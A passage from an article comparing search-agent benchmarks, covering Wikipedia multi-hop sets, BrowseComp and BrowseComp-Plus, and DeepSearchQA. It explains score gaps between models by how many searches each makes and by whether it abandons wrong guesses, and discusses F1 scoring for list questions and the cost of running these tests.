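|---|---|---|---|
| o3, DeepSeek-R1 | 64, 50 | – | BrowseComp-Plus: 63.5, 16.0 |
| o3, Search-R1 32B | 64, 67.5 | 29, 32.9 | BrowseComp-Plus: 63.5, 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.3, 90.7 | 58.3, 44.7 | BrowseComp: 72.1, 61.4 |

The Wikipedia scores for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the 400-question test by Xi, Huang and colleagues, and those for Search-R1 32B come from *Beyond Ten Turns*. Xiong and Zhang tested the two newer models on Wikipedia, and the LiveBrowseComp study tested both on BrowseComp with the same search tools. The BrowseComp-Plus scores all come from runs with the original dense retriever.

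o3 beat DeepSeek-R1 on both tests, but by very different amounts. A 14-point lead on a small sample from 2WikiMultiHopQA became a fourfold difference on BrowseComp-Plus. On WebDetective's hint-free questions, o3 scored 53.5% and DeepSeek-R1 20%. The gap between the two models seems to widen when the question gives less guidance.

The ranking doesn't hold for Search-R1 32B. It scored slightly higher than o3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue but solved only about a sixth as many BrowseComp-Plus questions. Its Wikipedia scores are probably inflated relative to o3's, because an LLM judge marked its answers, while o3 may have lost points for wording. But even after a large correction, those scores wouldn't predict the 53-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus.

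The number of searches explains much of the difference. On BrowseComp-Plus, Search-R1 32B made 1.7 searches per question, DeepSeek-R1 made 2.7, and o3 made 24. Two searches are often enough for a two-page question about a film's director, so an agent that stops there can do well on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it has almost no chance of finding the bread publication. Agents trained on short chains may even learn to stop early, because the reward doesn't encourage them to keep searching.

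BrowseComp questions also test whether an agent can abandon a wrong guess. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which did substantially worse on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.5 tended to drop guesses that didn't fit the clues and go back to the question. In one case, Opus 4.7 kept searching for Ichiran, a candidate answer that didn't fit. Chain questions seldom require an agent to abandon a guess, because it reads the bridge entity's name on a page instead of guessing it.

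How GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compare depends on the dataset. They tied on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where both were near the limit set by errors in the reference answers. GPT-5.4 led by 14 points on MuSiQue, close to its 11-point lead on BrowseComp. However, the BrowseComp lead disappears in the developers' own scores, which use each company's preferred tools and settings. Steel.dev lists those scores as 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 83.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

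A 2WikiMultiHopQA score is therefore a poor guide to a BrowseComp score. MuSiQue may be a better guide for agents that are allowed enough searches, but three pairs of models are too few to establish that. Agents also still have room to improve on MuSiQue. GPT-5.4's score of 58.3% is much further from 100% than the best BrowseComp scores are, although ambiguous questions account for some of the gap.

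### Questions that need a complete list

BrowseComp and the Wikipedia datasets share the limitation that an agent can stop as soon as it finds an answer that fits. DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 tasks in 17 fields, includes some that require a complete set of answers. Anthropic reports its results on DeepSearchQA as an average F1 score.

For example, an agent might have to list every film that Wally Van directed. Finding *Rough Going* would not be enough, and the agent can't rely on any single page to show that the list is complete. It has to decide when further searching is unlikely to find more films. Suppose there are ten. An agent that lists eight of them and no wrong titles has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. One that lists all ten and five wrong titles has an F1 of 0.8. A question about one film's director would not distinguish between these agents.

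An incomplete reference list would count against a thorough agent, because each correct film missing from the list would lower the agent's precision.

### Why keep the older sets?

BrowseComp is expensive to run, so researchers often test on a fraction of its questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* selected 120 of the 1,266 questions and used half of those for development, which left 60 for validation. *BrowseMaster* (2025) sampled 200 because of limits on its search service. With 60 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

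BrowseComp-Plus has no search fees, but running the model still costs money. At five excerpts of 512 tokens per search, GPT-5's 22 searches return up to 56,000 tokens per question, more than 13 times the total that Search-R1 allowed. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) tested only 100 questions, citing money and time. The same amount of text would be enough to run a small agent on well over 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, using a local copy of Wikipedia that returns the same results every time.

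The older sets also better separate small models that make few searches. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7B model scored 4.4 EM on BrowseComp-Plus before training and 5.3, 6.8 and 7.7 with successive training methods. The last gain, from 6.8 to 7.7, is about seven questions and could be chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, two 3B agents trained by different methods, Search-R1 and SAPO, scored 31.0 and 44.8, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

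This advantage is shrinking as small models learn to search for longer. The official BrowseComp-Plus page lists an 8B agent, SearchAgent-Zero, at 38.0% with 38 searches per question, well above Search-R1 32B. On the live-web version, Steel.dev lists AREX-2, an open 27B model, at 84.0% with up to 1,500 turns allowed.

Harder questions can also be based on Wikipedia. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) introduces BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a set of indirect, clue-based questions over 25.6 million Wikipedia documents. It measures whether an agent retrieves the right page within a fixed number of results. Like the older tests, it uses a free, repeatable corpus, but its questions lack the named starting point that makes the older ones easy to search for.
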